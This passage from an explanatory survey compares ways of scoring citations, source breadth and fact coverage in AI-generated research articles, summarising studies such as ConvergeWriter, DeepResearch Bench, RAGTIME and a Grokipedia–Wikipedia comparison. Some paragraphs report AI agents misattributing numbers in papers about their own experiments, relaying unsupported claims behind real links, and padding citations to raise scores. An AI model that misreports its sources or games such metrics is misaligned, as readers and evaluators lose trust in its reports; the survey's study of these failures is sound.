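- STORM simulates conversations between people with different perspectives, turns them into an outline, and writes section by section.
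- OmniThink builds a tree of information and a set of concepts before it writes an outline.
- ConvergeWriter collects the documents first, groups similar ones into clusters, and plans one chapter per cluster.

| Method | Reported length, 32B | Relative to Direct RAG | Cited documents, 32B | Coverage, 32B | Coverage, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RAG | 9,252 | 1.0 | 8.67 | 61.96% | 36.67% |
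| Two-Stage RAG | 68,525 | 7.4 | 3.54 | 2.08% | 7.12% |
| STORM | 24,105 | 2.6 | 7.95 | 35.84% | 24.91% |
| OmniThink | 35,917 | 3.9 | 9.52 | 43.22% | 53.88% |
| ConvergeWriter | 22,629 | 2.4 | 7.98 | 70.51% | 80.14% |

The labels 32B and 14B refer to the models that wrote the articles, which have 32 and 14 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues describe the lengths as word counts, but they look like character counts. In a separate test of computing requirements, the articles ran from about 1,400 to 10,800 words. The shortest and longest averages in the table are 6.6 and 6.3 times those figures, which is about the number of characters in an English word plus a space. That test used a different model, so this isn't proof. Because the unit is uncertain, the lengths are safe to use only as ratios.

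With the 32B model, coverage ranged from 2.08% for Two-Stage RAG, which wrote by far the longest articles, to 70.51% for ConvergeWriter. Long articles tend to score lower, but length can't fully explain the differences. With the 14B model, ConvergeWriter's articles were 5.3 times as long as Direct RAG's and had more than twice the coverage.

Ji and colleagues conclude that ConvergeWriter keeps its text strictly within the retrieved evidence, but their prompt lets the model use its own knowledge when the documents don't cover a point in the outline. The model may therefore have written some of the unsupported paragraphs from its own knowledge, as the prompt allowed.

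ConvergeWriter's lead almost disappeared when Ji and colleagues checked individual claims. For 30 of the topics, they had a model extract up to three claims from each article segment and gave a judge the five best-matching documents that the method had saved for that topic. The judge found support for 589 of 818 claims from ConvergeWriter (0.720) and 582 of 815 from Direct RAG (0.714). OmniThink scored 0.513, STORM 0.505 and Two-Stage RAG 0.057. The top two differ by 0.6 percentage points, and with this many claims, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four points.

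It's hard to say why the lead shrank, because the unit, the number of documents and the set of topics all changed. It may have shrunk partly because ConvergeWriter writes each chapter from a cluster of similar pages, which makes a single page more likely to support a whole paragraph. A Direct RAG paragraph that combines facts from two pages can fail document coverage even if each of its claims passes, as in paragraph 2 of the bridge article. The claim check also sampled about 27 claims per article from both methods, so it examined a smaller share of ConvergeWriter's articles, which were more than twice as long.

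An article can also score well by being vague. On AI and copyright, the judge found support for 30 of ConvergeWriter's 33 claims and 37 of STORM's 59. STORM wrote that the US Copyright Office rejected a portfolio of AI-generated art in 2023, but none of its saved documents mentioned this. ConvergeWriter discussed authorship and ownership in general terms and named no such event, so a reader looking for specific decisions would learn less from its claims.

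### Why more documents can lower coverage

Ji and colleagues also varied the number of documents, *k*, they fetched for each paragraph. For this test, they used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge and left out Two-Stage RAG.

| Documents per paragraph (*k*) | ConvergeWriter | Direct RAG | OmniThink | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.45% | 27.88% | 28.50% | 18.04% |
| 2 | 40.27% | 34.85% | 32.05% | 24.05% |
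| 3 | 52.22% | 42.42% | 35.10% | 26.73% |
| 5 | 45.73% | 40.61% | 32.58% | 31.82% |

Coverage should rise with *k*, because additional documents may contain support that the first lacks. It should never fall, because the five best matches include the three best. Yet coverage fell for three of the four methods between *k* = 3 and *k* = 5. ConvergeWriter lost 6.5 points, so the judge gave a wrong verdict on at least 6.5% of paragraphs in one run or the other.

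The likely cause is that the judge had too much to read. Ji and colleagues didn't shorten the documents, and they mention noise and context length as reasons to keep *k* at 2. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured a similar effect in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. When they placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, judges found 2 to 5 points fewer of the real errors in a text. Those judges became too lenient, whereas the fall in coverage means that Ji and colleagues' judge rejected more, so the result confirms only that extra documents make judges less accurate.

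An evaluator could avoid the fall by judging each document separately and keeping the most favorable verdict. But each extra document then gives the judge another chance to accept an unsupported paragraph. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported paragraphs when checking them against one document, and its errors are independent, it accepts about 10% of them with two documents and 23% with five.

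Shortening the documents helps only if the relevant part is kept. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Keeping only the beginning is much riskier, as Cochran (2026) discovered in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* after a script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. The judge found support for 18.9% of the cited claims from a system that retrieved passages and 40.2% of those from a system that used an AI-written wiki. With the full passages, the figures were 53.8% and 41.5%, which reversed the order. The cut had affected nearly all of the first system's claims and none of the wiki's. Ji and colleagues' claim check kept up to 12,000 characters of each document, which could still leave out evidence near the end of a long Wikipedia page.

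### What a search of the pool misses

A pool measure gives S3 full credit, although a reader who follows its citation finds nothing about traffic. Comparing a pool score with a citation score can reveal such problems. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) makes this comparison for answers to 47 scientific questions, with every system given the same ten documents for each question. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the ten documents supported 55.9% of the claims, but the documents the answers cited supported only 41.7%. For Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking, the figures were 55.3% and 52.8%. Michaels and Johnson used a single model as the judge and didn't calibrate it against people, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

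Even this comparison can miss a misplaced citation, because their citation score compares each claim with all the documents that the answer cites, not just those attached to the claim. The bridge article cites D1 to D4 somewhere, and those four pages contain all the support in the pool. Both scores would therefore be 7/10, and the faulty citations for S3 and S4 would go unnoticed.

A high pool score is also weak evidence that an article is accurate if the pool is poor. An article that faithfully repeats six unreliable pages scores 100%. The score also depends on which pages the system fetched. S6, the true sentence about the footpath, would pass without any change to the article if the system had also fetched a walking guide that mentions the footpath. This matters when systems search for their own sources, because each is then scored against a different pool.

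The step that matches claims to documents can fail too. If the search for paragraph 2 returned two pages about tolls, the judge would never see the traffic count in D4. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from errors of judgment by checking 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model, once using small sets of passages that people had selected as evidence and once using the full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. More elaborate search procedures that let the model ask follow-up questions didn't recover the loss.

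With the small stores, a single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of them the judge's prompt contained the complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it reached a decision, but automatic rules overturned it, for example because the verdict didn't match the judge's assessment of the passages. A claim can therefore fail a pool check even when its evidence is in the pool, and even when it is in the judge's prompt.

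The opposite error is a false match. If D5 described a neighbouring bridge whose second deck opened in 1974, a careless judge could accept S10. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows how common false matches can be among numbers, using 256 numerical claims from papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files led to 87–95% of these misattributed numbers being accepted. The rate is probably lower for web pages, because result files contain thousands of similar entries, but a bigger pool always offers more chances for a false match.

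### Tracing errors through the agents' notes

Because the agent that writes a deep research report often sees only other agents' notes, Hirsch and colleagues test each agent against the material it received. For each sentence that needs a citation, the test runs as follows:

1. A model extracts every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
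2. The evaluator removes passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. The evaluator keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, its citations are insufficient. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

Step 1 ignores citations and checks whether anything in a small pool of retrieved documents supports the text. On 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time (kappa 0.62), so individual labels are fairly unreliable.

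Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. These are the shares of sampled outputs with a mistake:

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing search results | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report | – | 61.6% | – |
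| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked on one page at a time. AI-Q's search summaries, which each cover several pages, were much worse than the other two systems' summaries, which each cover one. The systems also use different models, so the number of pages may not be the only cause.

Hirsch and colleagues trace each error in the final report backward, starting with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. If the orchestrator's sentence passes the test, they check the agent that wrote the supporting note, and continue until they find a mistake or reach an original document. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. These shares probably overstate its role because the search stops at the first mistake. If the orchestrator mishandles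 a note that was already wrong, they attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

Some of the traced errors show why an evaluator should use the original pages, not the notes, as the pool. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this. A researcher agent repeated it with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report with those links. The orchestrator's sentence would pass a check against its notes but fail a check against the pages.

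The results of the two checks can also differ in the other direction. The orchestrator wrote a sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety that included points missing from its notes, so the test labelled it a hallucination. Some of those points were in the cited article, which may have been in the model's training data. A pool check could have accepted them.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with the original snippets raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Report quality barely changed with either change. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the gains of about five points are promising but uncertain. A pool support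 rate could miss much of the benefit of the second change, since adding a missing citation to a sentence like S4 doesn't affect whether the pool supports it.

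## How many sources an article uses and how evenly

Citation breadth is how many different documents an article cites and how evenly it draws on them. Citation recall doesn't measure this. An article that paraphrased one web page and cited it after every sentence could have perfect citation recall, but a reader wouldn't learn whether anyone else agrees with that page.

### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure is the number of different documents cited, which an evaluator can also divide by the size of the retrieved pool. Citation density, the number of citations per thousand words, allows comparisons between articles of different lengths. None of these shows whether one document receives most of the citations, so evaluators also measure concentration. If *p*_d is the share of an article's citations that go to document *d*, the effective number of sources is

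*N*_eff = 1/Σ_d *p*_d².

In the bridge article, D1 receives four of the nine citations, D2 and D3 receive two each, and D4 receives one. The effective number is therefore 1/[(4/9)² + (2/9)² + (2/9)² + (1/9)²] = 81/25 = 3.24. It would be 4 if all four documents had equal shares, and it falls towards 1 as one document's share approaches 100%.

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. *Thirty years of primordial deuterium abundances* (2026) applies the inverse to an astronomy literature whose measurements come from 52 identifiable gas clouds. Papers use a few of those clouds so often that the effective number of clouds is about 16.

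| Measure | Bridge article |
|---|---|
| Different documents cited | 4 |
| Share of the pool cited | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Citations per 1,000 words | 134 (9 citations in 67 words) |
| Effective number of sources | 3.24 |
| Documents that help support a sentence citing them | 3 |

The last row leaves out D4, which supports only half of S9, and includes D2 and D3, which support S5 together. Three of the nine citations scored 0 for citation precision. Without them, D1 has four citations and D2 and D3 have one each, which lowers the effective number to 2.0. This number better describes how much the article depends on each source, but calculating it requires a support judge. Breadth alone can mislead. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, OmniThink cited more documents per article than ConvergeWriter but had much lower document coverage.

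Audits of search products usually report the Gini index instead. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) defines it for *U* sources as

*G* = (1/(2*U*²*x̄*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|,

where *x*ᵢ is the number of citations to source *i* and *x̄* is the average. It is 0 when every source has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sources have nearly all of them. For the four documents that the bridge article cites, *G* is 0.25. If the evaluator includes D5 and D6 with zero citations each, *G* doubles to 0.50, while the effective number stays at 3.24. The Gini index also can't distinguish an article that cites two documents equally from one that cites fifty equally, since both score 0. For a single article, the effective number is easier to interpret.

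The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts the sources cited in the text or those the product lists beside it. *DeepTRACE* measures the share of listed sources that the text never cites. It also measures source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to support every statement that any of them supports. If the bridge article listed its whole pool of six sources, two of them (D5 and D6) would be uncited, or 33%. D1 and D4 would be enough to cover the six sentences that can each be supported by a single page, so source necessity would also be 33%. In August 2025, YouChat's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left two-thirds of them uncited. GPT-5's deep research mode listed an average of 18 and cited them all.

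### Effective citations

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, combine a count with a check of support. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. They calculate "effective citations" as follows:

1. A language model extracts each statement in a report together with the web address it cites.
2. If several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the model keeps only one.
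3. The model reads each page and decides whether it supports the statement.
4. The number of supported pairs, averaged over the tasks, is the system's score.

They also report citation accuracy, the share of pairs in a report that pass, averaged over the tasks.

The bridge article has nine pairs if each sentence is one statement. S7 and S8 repeat facts already cited to D1, so removing those duplicates leaves seven pairs. D1 supports S1 and S2, and the other five pairs fail. Both pairs for S5 fail because the model reads only one page at a time. The article therefore has two effective citations and a citation accuracy of 2/7, or 29%.

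Both of those effective citations point to D1. The measure counts statements rather than documents, so a report that took a hundred facts from one page would have a hundred effective citations.

Du and colleagues tested these deep research products in April and May 2025. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

| System | Effective citations | Citation accuracy | Unsupported pairs per report |
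|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.2 | 81.4% | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.8 | 78.0% | about 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.3 | 90.2% | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 8.2 | 83.6% | about 2 |

Newer versions have replaced these products, but the table still shows how the measure works. Gemini had more than three times as many supported pairs as Perplexity and about seven times as many unsupported ones. The effective citations count leaves out unsupported pairs, so they don't lower a system's score.

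There is still a reasonable argument for counting. *TVIR* (2026), which uses a count with partial credit, points out that a system can get a high support rate by making only a few well-supported statements. A count rewards good support sustained over a longer, more detailed report.

The count is not adjusted for length or usefulness, so a system can raise its score by adding easy facts that nobody asked for, as long as a page supports them. Removing duplicates helps only when the repeated fact is cited to the same page. If S7 had cited a different page for the 1931 opening, it would have counted as a third effective citation. Reporting the count beside the accuracy and the length of the report would make such padding easier to spot.

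Readers can also reward padding. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people comparing two AI answers favoured those with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as citations that supported their claims, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29. People judging answers about scientific literature seem more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), the number of citations had less influence, and users preferred citations that matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalyzed votes on scientific answers and found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. Training a model on general users' votes may therefore teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

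### Citation density on Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Density corrects for article length, but it has other problems. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the articles of the same title on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok models. The study selected its sample from the Wikipedia articles with the most revisions and collected both versions in September 2026.

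| Per article | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average words | 10,201 | 11,785 |
| Average citations | 336.7 | 257.5 |
| Average citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| Standard deviation of that density | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| Elasticity of citations to length | 0.89 | 1.02 |

The elasticity is the percentage by which citations increase when article length increases by 1%. A Grokipedia article twice as long as another has about 2.03 times as many citations, almost exactly in proportion to its length. A Wikipedia article twice as long as another has about 1.85 times as many, so longer Wikipedia articles tend to have fewer citations relative to their length. The 95% confidence intervals for the elasticity are 0.97 to 1.08 for Grokipedia and 0.82 to 0.96 for Wikipedia.

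Grokipedia's citation density also varies much less from article to article. Length explains about two-thirds of the variation in its citation counts, compared with about two-fifths on Wikipedia. Grok may add citations at a steady rate whether or not a passage needs them. Or Wikipedia's longer articles may contain stretches that editors never finished referencing, in which case Grokipedia's steadier rate could be a good sign. The study didn't check whether the citations support the text, so it can't separate these explanations, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues caution that density doesn't establish support. In the bridge article, changing the citation for S3 from the toll page to the traffic page would fix an error and leave the density at 134.

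Wikipedia's density may be higher than Grokipedia's partly because Wikipedia editors sometimes cite two or three sources for the same sentence. A Wikipedia footnote can contain several sources, and the study counts each one, while a Grokipedia footnote contains only one. The higher density therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia cites a larger share of its claims.

Evenness is just as hard to interpret. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted the citations into eight types, such as academic work, news and user-generated content, and found that Grokipedia spreads its citations more evenly across them than Wikipedia does, partly because it cites less academic work and journalism. Wikipedia's share of academic citations is about 2.7 times Grokipedia's, and Grokipedia's share of citations to user-generated content is 4.9 times Wikipedia's. For an article on the Holocaust, citing mostly historical scholarship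 would probably be better than citing all eight types evenly.

An earlier paper, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), found that Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia on the same topics, but that its sources were rated less reliable overall. It used nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles, collected within days of the site's launch in October 2025. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's, and generally unreliable ones made up 5.4%, compared with 2.9%. Using ratings by Wikipedia's own editors favors Wikipedia, but ratings from outside Wikipedia also showed Grokipedia's sources to be less reliable. The 2026 study probably found fewer citations on Grokipedia because it examined a later version of the site and the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, which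 have hundreds of references.

### Concentration across many answers

A system can cite many documents in each answer but repeatedly draw them from the same websites. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 7,675 websites, of which 59.1% were cited once and 16.5% twice.

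The 25 most-cited sites, 0.3% of all sites, received 23.8% of citations, so most citations went to less-cited sites. Wikipedia came first, with about 3.6% of all citations. It is not surprising that many sites were cited only once, because the questions covered topics as different as mouth taping and tariffs. These sites show that the engines draw on a wide range of sources overall, but they don't show that any single answer does.

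The Gini index for all four engines together was 0.68, higher than for any engine separately (0.49 for Copilot to 0.65 for ChatGPT). ChatGPT cited the most sources per answer, 14.7 on average, but its citations were also the most concentrated. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found even higher concentration in Baidu's AI overviews, although they cited 15.0 sites each on average, not far below the 18.6 in Google's Chinese overviews. Baidu's Gini index was 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google, and a single site received 27.1% of Baidu's citations.

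The number of sources per answer also depends on how a company designs its product. In one day's sample in *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages per question, Copilot 4.5 and Perplexity 10.0. Perplexity's round number looks like a fixed limit, in which case it doesn't reflect how much evidence a question needed.

### From papers found to papers cited

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) examines whether Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, cites more documents when it finds a larger number of relevant ones. Asta searches a database of scientific papers, keeps the 50 most relevant passages, extracts quotes from them, and writes a report section by section. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked it ten questions about the study of science itself, such as how well the *h*-index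 measures researchers' impact, and asked them again four days later.

They found no relation between the number of relevant papers retrieved and the number cited. For one question, Asta found 45 relevant papers and cited 22. For another, it found 30 and cited 40. But ten questions are too few to rule one out. The correlation in their published figures is about 0.3 in each round, which is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one.

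In each round, half of the reports cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant. This is probably because Asta can also cite papers mentioned in the quotes it extracts, using only their abstracts. For these reports, dividing the number of papers cited by the number marked as relevant would give more than 100%. The share of the pool cited is meaningful only if the pool includes everything the system opened, not just the results of its main search.

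The reports also cite different documents from the same outlets. The ten reports in the first round had 262 references, 29% of them from *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and the preprint site arXiv. This is partly expected, since *Scientometrics* is a leading journal on these topics.

### Whether the same prompt gives the same sources

Repeating the questions changed Asta's references, sometimes by a lot. In the most stable case, 21 of the 22 papers cited in the first round appeared again in the second. In the least stable case, only 13 of 38 did.

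Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, found far less stability in one of Google's deep research agents. They ran one cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026 and compared every pair of reports using the Jaccard index,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of different items on both lists together. For the web addresses cited, the median was just over 0.01. Two reports with 79 sources each, the median number, would share about two of them. On the same scale, Asta's least stable question scores 0.24 and its most stable 0.78.

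The reports overlapped more in the topics they covered. The median overlap in the names they mentioned, such as organizations, products and hacker groups, was 0.12. It was highest for governments and known hacker groups, of which there are relatively few, and close to zero for security products and techniques.

The number of sources was much steadier than the sources themselves. Each report cited between 66 and 101 pages, but the reports had few pages in common, so counting pages alone would make the system seem more consistent than it was. The citations could still be correct despite the low overlap, since many pages can support the same claim and the same document can have several addresses. But each report cites only a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of the pages the system might have cited. A conclusion that depends on which pages were cited deserves less trust, and the only way to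 check whether it does is to run the prompt again.

Pykälä and Kaski tested one system with one prompt on one subject, and they don't claim that other systems are equally unstable. The open web also has many more interchangeable pages than a database of papers does. They couldn't tell whether the agent found different pages each time or found the same pages and chose differently among them.

### When more sources help

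For a simple fact, one good source is often enough. If D1 is the bridge's official record, it settles the opening date, and a second page that copied the date from D1 would raise the document count without adding evidence. The same applies to a press release that appears on twenty websites. A second source confirms a claim only if its information was obtained independently, and none of the breadth measures account for this.

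AI-written pages may make the problem worse, because they can restate other pages while looking like separate sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI detector on the cited pages whose text they could collect, and it classified about 16% of them as AI-generated.

Independent confirmation matters most when a source could be mistaken or dishonest. A rule requiring it would probably have stopped Google's AI and ChatGPT from repeating the BBC reporter's false hot dog ranking. *CompareDR* (2026) tests for confirmation one claim at a time. Its judge decides separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the collected evidence does, and its instructions forbid accepting a bad citation because other sources support the claim. This seems more useful than counting sources for the whole article, because it shows which claims depend on a single source.

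Breadth also matters when sources are likely to cover a subject differently. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three search engines with four language models on 1,901 news events in nine countries. The language models returned less diverse news sources. For people searching from their own country in their own language, 41.3% of the search engines' news results came from domestic outlets, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. An article about a Peruvian strike that cited ten foreign newspapers equally would have an effective number of 10, and so would one that cited five foreign and five Peruvian papers equally. To detect the difference, an evaluator has to classify the sources by country, or by whatever else divides opinion on the subject.

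Setting a minimum number of sources is therefore risky, particularly in training. Zhu and colleagues' reward gives some credit for citing at least six different sources, so a model could earn that credit on the bridge article by adding useless citations to D5 and D6.

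## Whether the article conveys what the sources contain

An article consisting only of S1, "The Harl Bridge opened in 1931", would have perfect citation recall, citation precision and pool support, but would leave out nearly everything a reader might want to know about the bridge. To measure what an article omits, an evaluator needs a list of the facts the article should contain, called nuggets. Nugget recall is the share of nuggets that the article conveys.

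### How people and models make nuggets

TREC introduced nuggets in 2003 to score answers to open questions. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists the facts, called nuggets, that belong in a good answer. The assessor labels a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential, then marks which nuggets each answer contains, even if the answer words them differently.

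This takes a long time. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, measured about 2.5 hours per topic just to write the nuggets. Their alternative, AutoNuggetizer, gives the work to GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages in stages, updating a list of at most 30 short facts as it goes.
2. It labels each fact vital or okay, and the 20 most important stay on the list.
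3. For each answer, it decides whether the text conveys each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully conveys. For a question about African rulers and the triangular slave trade, GPT-4o labeled the nugget that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms "vital" and the nugget that the trade increased slavery within Africa "okay".

Pradeep and colleagues compared this procedure with human work on the submissions to TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. When people edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets, which took about an hour per topic, and matched them to the answers by hand, the human and automatic rankings of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. When people also wrote the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.73, though on fewer topics. Within single topics, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54. Using the human-edited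 nuggets and automating only the matching raised the within-topic average from 0.49 to 0.66, so human work on the nuggets seems worthwhile for judging individual answers.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors about whether nuggets were conveyed. Given the same human-edited nuggets, it judged 27% fully conveyed, while the assessors judged 36% fully conveyed. In the same track, it was more lenient than assessors about whether citations supported sentences, so a judge's leniency depends on the task as well as the model.

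A nugget can also be a question with its acceptable answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Statue of Liberty's height, which is 305 feet in one document and 93 meters in another. If nuggets were statements, these could become two separate nuggets, and an article would need both figures for full marks. A single question with both figures as acceptable answers avoids this problem.

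### Nugget recall for the bridge article

Suppose a good article about the Harl Bridge needed ten facts. The example article conveys four of them: the opening date (S1), the span (S2), the daily traffic (S3) and the length of the toll period (S5). Its nugget recall is therefore 0.4. The page cited for the traffic figure doesn't contain it, so recall falls to 0.3 if a nugget counts only with a supporting citation.

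Neither figure depends on the other sentences. Deleting S10, the sentence about the invented second deck, or adding ten more invented claims would leave both unchanged. Nugget recall also doesn't depend on the article's length, unlike nugget density, which divides the number of nuggets conveyed by the number of words.

### The RAGTIME track

RAGTIME, a TREC track that began in 2025, scores nuggets and citations together. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems wrote English reports from about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request described a problem and the person asking. In one, an archaeologist preparing an expedition wanted theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. The track received 61 runs, each containing one system's reports on all the requests.

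Assessors from NIST evaluated reports of up to 2,000 characters in four phases:

1. **Relevance.** They read documents that the systems had cited or retrieved, and wrote out the useful facts in English.
2. **Nuggets.** They chose the main questions that a good report would answer for this requester, and turned the facts into question-and-answer pairs, 16 per request on average.
3. **Citations.** They judged whether each cited document fully supported its sentence.
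4. **Matching.** They compared each report sentence with the nuggets. Of 24,399 sentences, 9,485 (39%) mentioned at least one.

The citation phase needed 25,032 judgments, but people made only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work. GPT-5 Mini made the other 7,961. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81.

To see how much this mattered, Lawrie and colleagues rescored the runs as if every missing judgment had been "unsupported", then as if every one had been "supported". The ranking by nugget coverage had a tau of 0.998 with the first rescoring and 0.82 with the second, while the figures for sentence support were 0.91 and 0.48. GPT-5 Mini must therefore have rejected most of the pairs it judged. If it was too strict, the ranking by sentence support could be badly wrong, but the ranking by nugget coverage would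 change much less.

A nugget counts only if a sentence that conveys it passes RAGTIME's strict rule. Under this rule, each document the sentence cites must by itself support the whole sentence. In the bridge article, only S1, S7 and S8 pass, so the article would get credit for two of its ten nuggets, the opening date and the span. Its nugget coverage is therefore 0.2, and its sentence support (the share of sentences that pass the rule) is 0.3.

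The table gives results for five of the runs. The automatic scores come from Auto-ARGUE, which uses the assessors' nuggets but has a Llama model do the judging.

| Run | Coverage, human | Support, human | Coverage, automatic | Support, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC State, round robin | 0.232 | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.732 |
| Organizers' extractive baseline | 0.227 | 0.550 | 0.498 | 0.771 |
| Johns Hopkins, Crucible | 0.178 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.934 |
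| Johns Hopkins, GPT-5 searcher | 0.176 | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| GenAIus, question | 0.124 | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.653 |

Every run covered less than a quarter of the nuggets by the human count. Leaving a fact out and citing it badly both lower the published coverage score, which doesn't separate the two. The run with the best coverage had poor sentence support, and the one whose sentences were best supported scored well below it on coverage.

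Auto-ARGUE's coverage scores were often more than twice as high as the human scores, and the tau between the two rankings was 0.55. Auto-ARGUE ranked the GenAIus run fourth for coverage among the multilingual runs, but the run was near the bottom by human scores. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. This conclusion fits the automatic scores, which exceed 0.9 for several runs, better than the human scores, which never exceed 0.643.

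The track also reports F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and support. The F1 scores from human judgments are about half what they should be given the coverage and support scores, or less, probably because the calculation left out a factor of 2. This error wouldn't change the ranking, but it makes the reports look worse than they were.

### Scoring the documents and the article on one scale

A low nugget recall doesn't show whether the system failed to find a fact or found it and left it out. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, designed a framework called CRUX to separate the two. It replaces nuggets with sub-questions and asks how many of them a text can answer. For a set of retrieved passages *Z* and sub-questions *Q*,

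Cov(*Z*) = #{*q* ∈ *Q* : max_{*p* ∈ *Z*} *G*(*p*, *q*) ≥ *η*} / |*Q*|,

where *G*(*p*, *q*) is a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how well passage *p* answers question *q*, and *η* is the passing mark, normally 3. The same formula applied to the finished article gives its coverage.

Suppose single pages in the bridge pool answer nine of the ten questions, all but the length of the toll period. The pool's coverage is 0.9 and the article's is 0.4, so most of the loss happened in the writing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pool. The article's score includes the answer it gets by combining the two toll pages in S5, but the pool's score is based on the best single passage, so it doesn't count an answer that needs both pages. CRUX also ignores citations and doesn't test whether an answer is true.

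Ju and colleagues built the test sets from human-written summaries, each covering several news articles. They used a Llama model to write a request and sub-questions from each summary, then dropped the questions that none of the original articles answered. They could then assemble an "oracle" context, a small set of passages that together answer every remaining question. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the articles being evaluated. In the table, the practical retriever is the one with the highest coverage on each test set.

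| What the writer received | DUC: passages | DUC: article | Multi-News: passages | Multi-News: article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 26.7 | – | 21.4 |
| Best practical retriever | 56.6 | 44.4 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Oracle passages | 100 | 64.6 | 100 | 61.8 |

The articles left out more than a third of the answers, even though the prompt contained all of them. A stronger writer would probably leave out fewer. The human-written summaries covered 95.3% and 94.1%, but this is mainly a check on the judge, since the questions came from those summaries.

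Three annotators judged 30 of the articles, and their coverage scores correlated with the model's at 0.8 or more. They agreed only moderately with one another about individual questions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52).

### Whether better retrieval reaches the article
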